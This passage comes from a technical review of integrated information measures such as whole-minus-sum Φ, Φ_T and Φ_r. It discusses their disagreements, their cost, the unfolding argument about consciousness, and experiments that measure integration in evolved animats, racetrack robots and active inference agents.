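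This rule compares amounts of information without checking whether the sources carry the same information. When two unconnected cells each keep a random bit, each cell gives 1 bit about the pair's next state, so the rule counts 1 bit as redundant even though the bits are different. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit counts as synergy. Any measure that adds up synergy by this rule therefore assigns 1 bit to two cells that never interact.

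### Integrated information decomposition

The network's next state also has parts, so the way the cells hold information can change from one step to the next. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) classifies information by how the cells hold it before and after a step. Two cells can hold information in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In transfer, information moves from one cell alone to the other alone. In what the paper calls downward causation, information that the cells held only jointly is then held by one or both of them individually. Upward causation is the reverse. In causal decoupling, the cells hold the information only jointly at both steps.

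Three systems with the same whole-minus-sum Φ of 1 bit show what the classification adds. Each starts from two random bits.

| System | Form of integration | Φ_T | Downward causation + decoupling |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One cell copies the other, which becomes random | Transfer | 1 | 0 |
| One cell becomes the exclusive-or of both, and the other becomes random | Downward causation | 1 | 1 |
| Both become random, but keep the same parity | Decoupling | 0 | 1 |

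Parity records whether the number of ones is even or odd. In the parity system, the whole previous state does not predict either unit's next value, but it determines whether the two values will match. Φ_T does not capture this because it measures prediction of one unit at a time. The system also violates the assumption that units update independently.

In the same terms, whole-minus-sum Φ adds up transfer, downward causation, upward causation and decoupling, then subtracts information that was redundant at both steps. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues add the redundancy back to obtain a revised Φ. With the minimum rule it is

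revised Φ = Φ + min I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′),

where the minimum runs over all four pairings of an old cell with a new one. For the two identical cells this gives −1 + 1 = 0. It also gives 0 for the two unconnected cells, because neither cell predicts the other.

Φ_r has almost the same symbol as revised Φ but leaves out transfer and upward causation. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) defines it as downward causation plus causal decoupling, which together make up all the synergy in the old state. Two cells that swap values therefore have a revised Φ of 2 bits but, in principle, a Φ_r of 0, because each bit only moves from one cell to the other. Calculating the synergy with the minimum rule, however, gives a Φ_r of 1 bit both for the swapping cells and for two cells that never interact.

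### Emergent features

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory behind Φ_r. It defines a feature of a system, computed from its present state alone, as causally emergent if the feature predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. Parity is an example of a feature computed this way. The paper proves that a system has a causally emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about the future, so a researcher can detect the capacity for emergence without first guessing the feature.

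For example, suppose ten cells take random values at each step but preserve their parity 90% of the time. The whole state gives about 0.53 bits of information about the next state, but no group of nine cells gives any. The definition can also be extended beyond synergy between pairs by requiring that no group of up to k parts carry the same information.

According to the 2022 review, the quantities with "causation" in their names describe the effects of interventions only if the probabilities used to compute them do, and probabilities from passive observation generally support only claims about prediction. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) also objects that the original index of downward causation does not identify which unit the whole affects. In the exclusive-or system, for example, the whole determines one cell and leaves the other random. The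 review's definition for a chosen group of units answers much of this objection, but Φ_r itself is a total.

A more basic objection is that the results depend on what a researcher counts as a part. In the parity system, a researcher could describe the two cells by their parity and the value of the second cell. The parity then looks like a unit that keeps its value, the second cell is random, and whole-minus-sum Φ falls from 1 bit to 0. Mediano and his co-authors reply in the review that a theory of parts and wholes should give different answers for different parts. This reply is reasonable for neurons or robots joined by hinges, which have clear boundaries, but less reassuring for an artificial network, where a change of coordinates can leave the behaviour the same.

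### Gaussian variables and two halves

Neural networks usually have continuous activations, and estimating their joint probabilities takes a great deal of data. Most researchers therefore assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian, so that correlations determine every information quantity. For two variables with correlation ρ,

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.32 bits, and one of 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. With more variables, determinants of covariance matrices replace 1 − ρ².

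Estimates of synergy usually assume that the variables are Gaussian, which hides any nonlinear dependence. In the exclusive-or system, the standard example of synergy, the new value is uncorrelated with either old value, so the Gaussian formula gives 0 bits when the true value is 1.

Measuring integrated information in a network of ordinary size requires many simplifications, as Pigozzi and Levin's method shows. They record 64 units of a trained agent's network and transform each unit's activity to make it more Gaussian, although about 29% of the units still fail a normality test. They then calculate the mutual information between every pair of units one step apart and use the resulting graph to approximate the weakest cut into two groups. Finally, they average the activity in each group and decompose the information that the two averages carry forward.

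The method reduces 64 units to two group averages. If one unit rises whenever another in its group falls by the same amount, their changes cancel in the average, and any information those changes carry is lost. The result is best understood as a measure of how two broad signals in the network interact.

### How far the measures agree

Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six measures on simulated networks with Gaussian noise. Their simplest network has two nodes. At each time step, each node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both nodes' current values, plus noise. The table shows the effect of correlating the noise in the two nodes while keeping the connections the same. Values are in bits, and Φ_T does not account for outside influences.

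| Correlation of the noise | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Φ-atomic | Φ_T | Revised Φ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Φ-atomic quadruples while the other three measures fall, so whether a researcher concludes that the network has become more or less integrated depends on which measure they use.

The 2018 comparison covered six measures: whole-minus-sum Φ; the general form of Φ-atomic; integrated synergy; a decoder-based measure of how much ignoring the links between parts worsens reconstruction of the past; a geometric measure of the distance to a system with those links cut; and causal density, the average transfer between parts. On larger networks, whole-minus-sum Φ behaved erratically and the general form of Φ-atomic mostly reflected the correlation of the noise. The geometric measure mainly followed connection strength. The researchers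 preferred integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density, which tended to be highest when a network was neither fragmented nor uniform.

The measures agreed more about which networks were most integrated. Among six networks of eight nodes, four measures ranked a simple one-way ring first, and all six measures ranked the fully connected network last. But the order depended on the overall strength of the connections, and when connections were weaker, the top-ranked networks were ones that an earlier study had optimised for Φ. The rankings also did not match the usual idea of a complex network. Several measures correlated at about −0.4 with an index of small-world structure, which combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes.

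The 2025 decomposition explains part of this disagreement, because each measure depends on a different combination of the 16 forms of information. Even transfer entropy, which Φ_T sums in a two-unit system, mixes transfer with other effects. In recordings from 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than from heart rate to breathing. Downward causation accounted for most of this difference, and pure transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions.

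The revised Φ does not seem to depend strongly on the redundancy rule. Across 1,053 sets of time series from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, its values under two rules had a rank correlation of 0.95. In a simulation of activity in the whole human brain, the revised Φ peaked near the setting that best matches data from awake people, while whole-minus-sum Φ became sharply negative there.

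Langer and colleagues compared Φ_T and multi-information with the measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0 in the same simulated agents. The Φ of IIT 4.0 correlated with that of IIT 3.0 and with system phi, but all three correlated less strongly with Φ_T and multi-information. The researchers find even a weak correlation surprising because the calculations are so different, and they take it as a sign of some consistency in the theory. However, a weak correlation is not enough to justify replacing a measure that takes a lot of computation with one that takes little.

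### The cost of larger networks

The number of possible cuts grows extremely quickly with the number of units.

| Units | All ways to divide them into parts | Cuts into two parts | Cuts into equal halves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 511 | 126 |
| 16 | About 10.5 billion | 32,767 | 6,435 |

Checking every way to divide 16 units into parts would take about four months at a thousand divisions per second. Edlund and colleagues handled up to 18 units with a faster exact algorithm. Schossau and colleagues found exact calculation cumbersome at 16 neurons when they had to repeat it for every agent in an evolving population, and essentially infeasible above 24. The measures in IIT 3.0 and 4.0 take even more computation because they also require examining groups within the network, and Langer and colleagues stopped at four binary units.

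Restricting the search to cuts that divide the network into equal halves leaves fewer to check, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of units. Approximate methods that use the network's structure to choose a few promising cuts have handled networks of hundreds of units. Φ-atomic and Φ_T need no search, but they require probabilities for the whole network. Sixteen binary units have 65,536 states and about 4.3 billion possible transitions, so a short recording cannot sample them all.

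### Consciousness or dynamics

Tegmark considers it fairly uncontroversial that consciousness requires integration. If a conscious system consisted of two nearly independent parts, each part would presumably have its own experience, and there would be no single experience of the whole. The much stronger claim of IIT is that integration, as the theory defines it, is also sufficient for consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others have criticized that claim.

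Evidence from brains bears mostly on the weaker claim. According to Tegmark, a measure inspired by complexity theory correctly predicted who was conscious in a group that included people who were awake, dreaming, in deep sleep, sedated or locked in. Pigozzi and Levin cite research in which Φ_r reflected reduced awareness in patients. Such results could show that integration falls when people lose consciousness, but not that a machine with the same score would have experiences. Supporters of IIT and supporters of theories based on predictive processing are jointly testing predictions on which the theories differ.

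The measures that researchers can apply to agents also differ from those IIT ties to consciousness. Mediano, Seth and Barrett warn against treating measures based on observed probabilities as approximations to the theory's own Φ, which concerns what a mechanism could do in any state. Langer and colleagues likewise distinguish the amount of information a network integrates from the amount of consciousness IIT would assign to it. Pigozzi and Levin use Φ_r only to measure how integrated an agent is, not as a hallmark of consciousness.

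## Whether prediction or control requires integration

The expanded formulas for Φ-atomic and Φ_T both contain I(X;X′), the information that a network's present state gives about its next one. They also contain two other terms, one of which can cancel I(X;X′) completely, so a network whose present state better predicts its next one is not necessarily more integrated.

### An identity and its assumptions

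Schossau and colleagues define Φ-atomic as Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Xᵢ′) − H(X|X′). A conditional entropy is an entropy minus a mutual information, so H(Xᵢ|Xᵢ′) = H(Xᵢ) − I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ′), and the same holds for the whole network. Substituting and regrouping gives

Φ-atomic = I(X;X′) + [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)] − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ′).

The expression in brackets is the multi-information of the present state, and the last sum adds up the information that each unit carries about its own next state. This step holds for any network.

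Φ_T needs three assumptions. The formula from Langer and colleagues is Σᵢ I(Xᵢ′;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ,W). If nothing outside influences the network, W drops out. Because Xᵢ and X₋ᵢ together make up X, each remaining term equals H(Xᵢ′|Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ′|X). If the units also update independently once the previous state is fixed, the entropies H(Xᵢ′|X) add up to H(X′|X), and

Φ_T = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ′|Xᵢ) − H(X′|X) = I(X;X′) + [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ′) − H(X′)] − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ′).

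The brackets now contain the multi-information of the next state instead of the present state. In a stationary network, whose statistics do not change over time, the two multi-informations are equal, so Φ_T equals Φ-atomic.

Each assumption is needed. When two independent random bits are both replaced by their exclusive-or, the multi-information rises from 0 to 1 bit during the step, so Φ-atomic is 1 bit and Φ_T is 2 bits. When both cells copy the same fresh coin toss, they do not update independently, so Φ-atomic is 1 bit and Φ_T is 0.

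The assumption that nothing outside influences the network is the least realistic one for an agent, because its sensors feed the network at every step. The identity still holds if every term is conditioned on W and the units update independently given X and W. For the two cells that copy a coin toss, treating the toss as a sensor reading makes every term zero.

### Equal prediction, different wiring

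If two cells each hold a random bit, the pair has 2 bits of predictive information whether the cells keep their bits or swap them. Φ_T subtracts the information that each cell's state gives about its own next state. This leaves zero when the cells keep their bits, so Φ_T is positive only when they swap them.

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) studies a larger family of such networks. Each unit copies one unit, possibly itself, and no two units copy the same one. Each copy is correct with probability η. If all states are equally likely, n units have n[1 − h(η)] bits of predictive information regardless of which unit copies which, where h(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η.

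The table covers all six ways to wire three units, with η = 0.75 and all figures in bits. The Φ_T values follow from the identity, which subtracts 0.19 bits for each unit that copies itself. System phi, IIT 4.0's score for the whole network, is calculated for the state in which all three units are on.

| Wiring | Number of networks | I(X;X′) | Φ_T | System phi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every unit copies itself | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
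| Two units copy each other, one copies itself | 3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0 |
| The units form a ring | 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Only one in n of these wirings forms a single ring. Nine in ten of the ten-unit networks therefore have a system phi of zero, even though all of them are equally predictable from their own past states.

Better prediction can even reduce integration. A 2026 revision of IIT 4.0 limits system phi by how uncertain the predicted state is. For two units that copy each other, Tanabe derives

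system phi = min{2η² log₂(2η), −2 log₂ η}.

This measure rises from 0 when the copies are random to about 0.75 when η is 0.77, then falls back to 0 when the copies are perfect. Predictive information rises throughout, from 0 to 2 bits. A pair of units that maximised predictive information would therefore have no integration by this measure, but would have the maximum Φ_T of 2 bits.

Tanabe's main result is that networks with the same preferences and the same model of their observations have the same expected free energy when all their units are on, because every wiring then gives the same probabilities for the next state. The result covers one step from one kind of state, without actions or learning. Tanabe points out that a richer active inference model could represent the wiring explicitly.

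Small changes to a network can also affect the two quantities very differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated system phi with the same limit for a network of four units, each of which outputs the parity of the other three and is right about 82% of the time. If one unit becomes less reliable by under a ten-millionth, system phi drops from 1.13 to 0.33 bits, while predictive information hardly changes. The drop occurs because the theory selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, but defines system phi as that cut's total damage, up to the limit. While the four units are equally reliable, cuts that disable one unit tie with a cut that disables all four, and the theory selects the one with the larger total. Once one unit is the least reliable, the cut that disables only that unit does the least damage per severed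 connection, so it is selected instead.

### Sensors, actions and inner links

Most intrinsic objectives are defined over sensors and actions rather than a network's own states, so they constrain integration even less. The agent that reads a clock every hour gets about 3.6 bits of predictive information whether its memory cells keep their values, swap them or do not exist.

Empowerment concerns the boundary between the agent and the world, while Φ concerns the links inside the agent. Memory can help an agent use its control, as with the lamp whose buttons swap functions, but a designer could store two such hidden modes in two cells that never interact.

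Connections inside an agent can weaken its connection with the world. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, simulated a ring of three units in which the environment drives a sensor, the sensor drives a motor and the motor drives the environment. They added a link from the motor back to the sensor and varied its strength. All three units together had the highest Φ when this link was weak, while the sensor and motor alone had the highest Φ when it was strong. But with the strong link, the motor's influence on the sensor almost completely outweighed the environment's. An agent can be highly integrated and still have little empowerment if it cannot sense the effects of its actions.

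The researchers also evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. Agents with stronger links to the environment did better. Aguilera and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming easy enough to solve by only reacting.

### The argument from equal behaviour

A more general argument covers every objective that refers only to an agent's behaviour. It concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals never return to a unit they have left, and recurrent networks, in which they can. It has three premises:

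1. The score depends only on the agent's observations and actions.
2. For any recurrent controller and any finite number of steps, some feed-forward controller behaves in the same way.
3. Feed-forward networks have zero Φ in IIT 3.0 and 4.0.

For every recurrent agent, there is therefore a feed-forward agent that scores just as highly with no integration, so no objective of this kind can guarantee that Φ is positive.

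The second premise relies on a construction called unfolding, which gives each time step its own copy of the network. Suppose an agent sees a card and has to name its colour five steps later. Two cells could pass this information back and forth until then, or a chain of cells could pass it along in one direction. The chain works for as many steps as it has links. He and colleagues prove that n(T+1) units can reproduce what a network of n units does over T steps, including the probabilities of its random errors. If the agent acts at every step, each copy must also receive the sensor reading and control the motors at its own step. The unfolded network has zero Φ because its first layer receives no input from the other units, so cutting that layer off from their input changes nothing.

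Sometimes a feed-forward equivalent needs no extra units. He and colleagues compare a four-unit parity network with a four-unit chain in which each unit copies the one before it. In both, the output matches the input from two steps earlier 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units started in. System phi is 0.28 bits for the parity network and 0 for the chain. The match is specific to this delay, and they behave differently after one or three steps.

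The argument requires only that an integrated network and a feed-forward one score equally, and evolution can produce such pairs without anyone unfolding a network. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes 50 populations of animats that evolved for 60,000 generations to catch blocks one cell wide and avoid blocks three cells wide. Their brains had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake, and six of these had recurrent connections. Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats, one with a feed-forward brain and a Φ of 0, and the other with two hidden units that influence each other and form an integrated system. Selection for performance alone could not favour either.

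### The unfolding argument about consciousness

Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use the same mathematics against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure, including IIT. They argue from four premises. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rest on people's reports. Any recurrent system has a feed-forward equivalent with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa. Experiments on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two. Finally, scientists cannot assume in advance that some pattern of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to explain the basis of consciousness in the brain.

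They conclude that such theories are either false or untestable. If someone's hearing depended on a feed-forward implant that sent the rest of the brain exactly the signals it used to receive, the person would still report hearing rain. The theory is false if the person hears the rain consciously, and untestable if they don't, because their reports would be the same either way.

Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ without changing behaviour. A designer can insert a highly integrated device into a feed-forward network and follow it with feed-forward layers that undo the device's changes to the signal. An objective that depends only on behaviour therefore places no upper limit on Φ either.

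### Scores that refer to internal states

The first premise is true of one-step predictive information and empowerment, but not of every intrinsic objective. Information gain and free energy depend on the agent's beliefs, and non-trivial informational closure depends directly on M.

An objective's dependence on beliefs is only weak evidence that it requires integration, because a belief is a set of probabilities, and networks with different wiring can encode the same probabilities. If a score depends on internal states only through the beliefs they encode, a designer can treat those beliefs as an additional output and unfold the network as before.

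Langer and colleagues had to choose how to divide an active inference agent's internal state into parts before they could measure its integration, because free energy does not determine the division. They used units whose next values could each depend on the whole previous state. They note that many active inference models make the stricter assumption that each part depends only on its own past and the agent's action. Such a model has zero Φ_T by definition, however low its free energy becomes.

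Closure does not require links between parts either, as with the two memories that each alternate in step with a separate lamp.

### Limits on size

The second premise holds only if the agent has enough units. A feed-forward equivalent of a ten-unit controller that updates 25 times a second would need about 900,000 units to cover an hour. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, identifies a class of recurrent networks that no realistic feed-forward network could replace. An agent with a limited number of units may therefore need feedback to get the highest score, as animats with small brains sometimes do in harder tasks. Doerig and colleagues accept that feed-forward networks usually need many more units, but mention image recognition as an exception.

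However, a size limit does not always force feedback. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) gives a two-cell example. At each step, the first cell becomes 1 only if both were 1, and the second becomes 1 if either was. State 10 therefore turns into 01, and the other three states do not change. The cells influence each other, and Φ is positive in every state.

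Exchanging the names of states 01 and 11 gives a code in which 10 turns into 11 and the other three states do not change. A simpler network can produce these transitions. Its first cell keeps its value, and its second becomes 1 if either cell was 1. Nothing passes from the second cell to the first, so Φ is 0. This network has the same number of cells as the original, and it remains equivalent for any length of time because each cell can still feed back to itself.

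The example is less decisive for an agent than for an isolated network. Renaming the states changes what each cell's value means, so a motor that reads the cells would need a new rule and possibly extra units to carry it out. Hanson and Walker's systems also have no inputs except the passage of time. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes guarantees a one-way version of every finite machine, but it may need more states. Hanson and Walker say that some eight-state computations cannot run on three binary cells without feedback. An objective that required one of these computations in an agent with three such cells would force feedback, though feedback alone does not guarantee a positive Φ.

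### One-way influence

Whether the third premise holds depends on the measure. IIT 3.0 and 4.0 require influence in both directions, but Φ_T counts influence in either direction. In the example from Hanson and Walker, renaming the states reduces Φ_T from 1 bit to 0.5 bits if all four states are equally likely. The parity network of He and colleagues has a Φ_T of about 1.25 bits, and the chain that matches its behaviour has about 0.35 bits. Replacing a recurrent controller with a feed-forward one can therefore change Φ_T considerably without making it zero.

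Some behaviour does guarantee integration as measured by Φ_T. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss at every step and has to report the toss before last, using deterministic cells that hold one bit each. If no cell influences another, each toss result can only leave a cell alone, set it to a fixed value or flip it. Seeing the same result three times in a row therefore has the same effect as seeing it once. The sequences 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 then leave every cell in the same state, although the toss before last was 0 in the first sequence and 1 in the second. An agent that always reports correctly must therefore have cells that influence one another, so its Φ_T is positive.

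Even this guarantee depends on what counts as a unit. A single cell with four states could store both of the last two tosses, and an agent built that way would have no integration to measure.

### Replies from integrated information theorists

Supporters of IIT accept that behaviour does not determine Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks that behave identically and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states but differ in causal structure, and summarises the point as "being is not doing". An earlier paper, *Consciousness* (2014), concludes that a feed-forward system that reproduced a human brain's behaviour would have zero Φ and be a "perfect" zombie.

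They also offer a reason to expect integration in practice. Albantakis argues that when resources are scarce and the environment is complex, integrated networks need fewer units and connections than feed-forward networks that do the same job, and adapt more flexibly. Doerig and colleagues largely agree. They think Φ may track consciousness in people because brains have to fit inside skulls, but they deny that this makes the two identical. This reply treats integration as a likely result of limited resources, which is a weaker claim than that prediction or control requires it.

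Another reply to the unfolding argument, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) attributes to Albantakis (2020), is that it ignores first-person experience. On this view, healthy adults can check their reports against their experience, but a feed-forward substitute would have none. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT separates consciousness from anything measurable, so experience cannot influence what anyone reports. IIT's supporters would then have no reason to trust reports of experience, although the theory's axioms rest on them.

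Other critics reject the premise that excludes brain activity as evidence. They argue that the premises together would count against almost every theory of consciousness, and that the argument fails without the one excluding brain activity. Internal measurements can distinguish networks that behave alike. He and colleagues calculate that no number of input-output trials at the two-step delay could distinguish their parity network from the chain, whereas recording one interior unit would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Such a recording would identify the integrated network, but the two sides disagree about whether that network is also the conscious one.

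## Integration measured in agents trained for other goals

An agent can perform well without an integrated network, but evolution or training might favour integrated networks, especially when units are limited. Several groups have tested this by evolving or training agents for another goal, such as crossing a maze, and then measuring the integration of their networks. Integration rose with performance in some agents and fell in others.

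### Animats in a maze

Edlund and colleagues evolved animats to travel through a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. A beacon in each doorway showed whether the next door was to the right, but only while the animat stood there, so it had to remember the signal. Each brain had 12 on-off units (six sensors, two motors and four internal units) connected by probabilistic logic gates. The researchers ran 64 separate populations of 300 animats for 50,000 generations, selecting for progress through the maze. They took a late ancestor from each population, tested it in ten unfamiliar mazes, and compared its performance with several measures of its brain activity.

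| Measure | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---:|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.94 |
| Φ-atomic | 0.78 |
| Multi-information | 0.78 |
| Information from readings to next actions, I(S;A′) | 0.63 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, with every unit separate | 0.55 |
| Predictive information of the whole brain, I(X;X′) | 0.34 |

The difference between the first and last rows is the most relevant result for intrinsic objectives. Performance was only weakly related to how well a brain's present state predicted its next one, but strongly related to Φ.

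The high correlations may partly reflect a single evolutionary step. Most runs either exceeded 70% of the maximum performance or stayed below about 60%, depending on whether the animats had evolved a memory for the beacon. A measure that separates two groups of runs but is unrelated to performance within either can reach a rank correlation of 0.75. This could account for most of the correlation for Φ-atomic, but not for all of the 0.94.

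These animats could have high Φ with a simple internal network. The main complex almost always had a Φ below 2 bits and usually contained only sensors and motors, sometimes with a memory unit. The best animat used only one of its four internal units and reached 88% of the maximum, close to the 93% reached by the researchers' hand-written controller.

### Harder tasks and small brains

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested whether harder tasks lead to more integration. Like the animats in *A Tale of Two Animats*, theirs had up to four hidden units and had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. A gap separated the animats' two sensors, so only blocks at least three cells wide could trigger both at once. In the first task, an animat could therefore identify a block to avoid from a single reading, but it needed memory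 to tell which way the block was moving. In the second task, it needed memory to do either. In the fourth, it had to combine readings from at least three time steps.

For each task, the researchers evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations and traced the ancestry of one animat from each population. At regular intervals along each lineage, they calculated Φ, as defined in IIT 3.0, and averaged it over the states the animat's brain entered during the task. The last two columns show how Φ and the score varied together within these lineages.

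| Task | Catch widths | Avoid widths | Average final score | Average correlation of Φ with score | Lineages with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 12 of 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 24 of 50 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 24 of 50 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 33 of 50 |

Animats could solve the easier tasks without integration. In the first task, only six of the 13 perfect animats had a positive Φ, and in the second, 16 of 22 did. In the fourth task, no animat with a Φ of zero scored above 89.8%, and all eight lineages that ended above 90% had integrated brains. The best animat scored 97.7% and had an average Φ of 1.13.

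The researchers also raised integration without changing the blocks. Disabling one sensor in the first task forced the animats to rely more on memory, and both Φ and the number of concepts (groups of units with an irreducible causal role) increased. Disabling one motor also increased Φ. Adding 1% noise to the sensors made no difference on average. The 20 lineages that coped best with the noise evolved more concepts, but the increase in the size of their main complexes was not statistically significant.

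In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) attribute the advantage of integrated brains to doing more with fewer units and connections. This mattered because the animats had at most four hidden units.

Animats with integrated brains also solved the same task in more ways. Among all the animats that performed the first task perfectly, those with a positive Φ showed 332 patterns of behaviour and those with a Φ of zero showed 44. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that this variety could help a population adapt when its environment changes.

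In these animats, the predictive information of the brain's states rose along with Φ. Predictive information increased during evolution in every task and was highest in the fourth. The information that sensor readings gave about actions peaked early and then declined in the first two tasks, as the animats relied more on memory.

### Work done by the body

An agent's body can do some of the work its controller would otherwise have to do, which researchers call morphological computation. A soft hand, for example, can hold a fragile object with less precise control than a metal hand needs. Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, asked how morphological computation affects integration.

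The researchers simulated two-wheeled robots on a racetrack, where touching a wall was fatal. Each robot had two on-off sensors for detecting walls, two controller cells and two motor cells. The researchers calculated policies that gave the robots a good chance of surviving their next two moves, rather than training them. They did this from 100 random starting points for each of ten sensor lengths. A longer sensor detects a wall sooner, which changes how much the controller has to compute.

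The measure of morphological computation was I(S′;S|A), the information that one sensor reading gives about the next when the action is known. This is one-step predictive information with the action held fixed. It rose as the robots' sensors became longer, while the controller's integration, measured by Φ_T as how much its cells help predict one another, fell steadily.

The results only partly support the conclusion that the body relieved the controller of work. Φ_T was highest with the shortest sensors, when the controller had almost no influence on the motors. It also fell as the sensors got longer in robots whose controllers had no connection to the motors. Survival could not have depended on how these controllers processed information, so the decline must have had some other cause, perhaps the change in the readings they received. The measure of morphological computation has a similar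 weakness. Very long sensors detect a wall most of the time, which makes the next reading easy to predict but does not help the robot. The robots survived best with medium-length sensors.

Langer and Ay therefore recommend also measuring the flow of information into and out of the controller. At medium sensor lengths, both flows were fairly strong, and robots with a connected controller survived more often than those without one. Integration probably mattered at these lengths, although Φ_T was lower than in robots with short sensors.

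### Integration while learning

Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, propose that agents need a complex controller to learn, which would explain why an agent has one even if a good body makes it unnecessary. In their example, a child on a bicycle has to discover that riding faster can be easier before the bicycle's own stability becomes useful.

In this version of the racetrack, robots that touched a wall got stuck until they turned away from it. A robot's success rate was the share of 20,000 steps it spent not stuck. Some robots planned using transition probabilities recorded directly from experience. Others had to learn an internal model that predicted the next sensor reading from their action and the state of their two controller cells. The researchers simulated 1,000 robots of each type for every sensor length.

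Learning a model was difficult, and a success rate of 16.8% was enough to place a robot in the best third. In this group, Φ_T rose during the first 400 steps and then fell to between about 0.05 and 0.15. In the less successful robots it stayed at about 0.3 to 0.38, so their final networks were more integrated. The successful robots ended with slightly higher morphological computation, 1.64 compared with 1.5.

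The robots that used recorded probabilities hardly needed their controllers. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the recording after between 50 and the full 20,000 steps, and the robots then relied on the probabilities recorded so far. Among the more successful robots, a longer recording led to more morphological computation and less effective integration, which is Φ_T multiplied by the strength of the flows into and out of the controller. Because the researchers set the length of the recording, this result is better evidence of causation than the comparison between successful and unsuccessful learners. It suggests that a more accurate model reduces the controller's role on a simple racetrack.

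### Free energy and Φ

The opposite prediction is that minimising free energy, an upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are under its own model, could maximise integrated information. Langer and colleagues trace this idea to *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), in which Friston, Wiese and Hobson look for a physical basis for the mind in systems with a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a boundary of states, such as sensors and actions, through which the inside and outside of a system affect each other.

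Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) took a first step towards testing how integrated information theory and the free energy principle fit together. In *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, they extended an earlier study of evolving animats and found that Φ fluctuated with surprisal, the improbability of what a system encounters. This link does not show that an agent becomes more integrated as it learns to avoid surprise.

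Langer, van Oostrum and Ay tested the idea more directly in 2026. They trained active inference agents on the racetrack and gave them a preference for readings that showed no contact with a wall. Each agent's model had two, three or four on-off internal units, and the researchers trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps they recorded several measures of integration. They also estimated the free energy by averaging over 100 steps how surprising each reading was given the agent's prediction.

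In the second half of training, agents with lower free energy tended to have higher Φ_T and multi-information. The relationship grew stronger with more units, and the rank correlations were strongly negative for four units. The Φ of IIT 3.0 showed a similar but weaker trend. Correlations with the surprise of individual readings were between 0 and −0.3 for the Φ of IIT 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for the Φ of IIT 4.0, and around 0 for system phi. Langer and colleagues conclude that free energy seems to be related to the integration of information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it.

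The stronger correlations could arise because free energy and Φ_T both reflect how much structure the model has acquired, without either affecting the other. If a model's internal units changed at random, its Φ_T would be zero and it would predict readings badly. As the agent learns regularities, its predictions improve, and the present state of the units determines more of the next one.

Free energy also had little correlation with success, measured as the share of time an agent avoided the walls. The correlation was 0.01 for two units, −0.08 for three and −0.11 for four. A few agents had very low free energy but were stuck almost all the time. An agent that stays against a wall can have very predictable readings, much like the agent in the dark room that critics of the free energy principle describe. When the researchers excluded agents with a final success rate below 2%, the correlations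 strengthened, but only to between −0.2 and −0.31.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents had to learn all three parts of their model together: the probabilities of the starting states, how internal states change, and which readings they produce. That version failed. The agents generally ended up always turning left or always turning right, and their internal states became unrelated to their readings. The researchers solved this by estimating the probabilities of readings from samples, so that the agents no longer had to learn them. The reported correlations therefore come from agents that learned only part of their model. Langer and colleagues suggest that updating the parts at different speeds might allow agents to learn all three.

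### Reward and Φ_r

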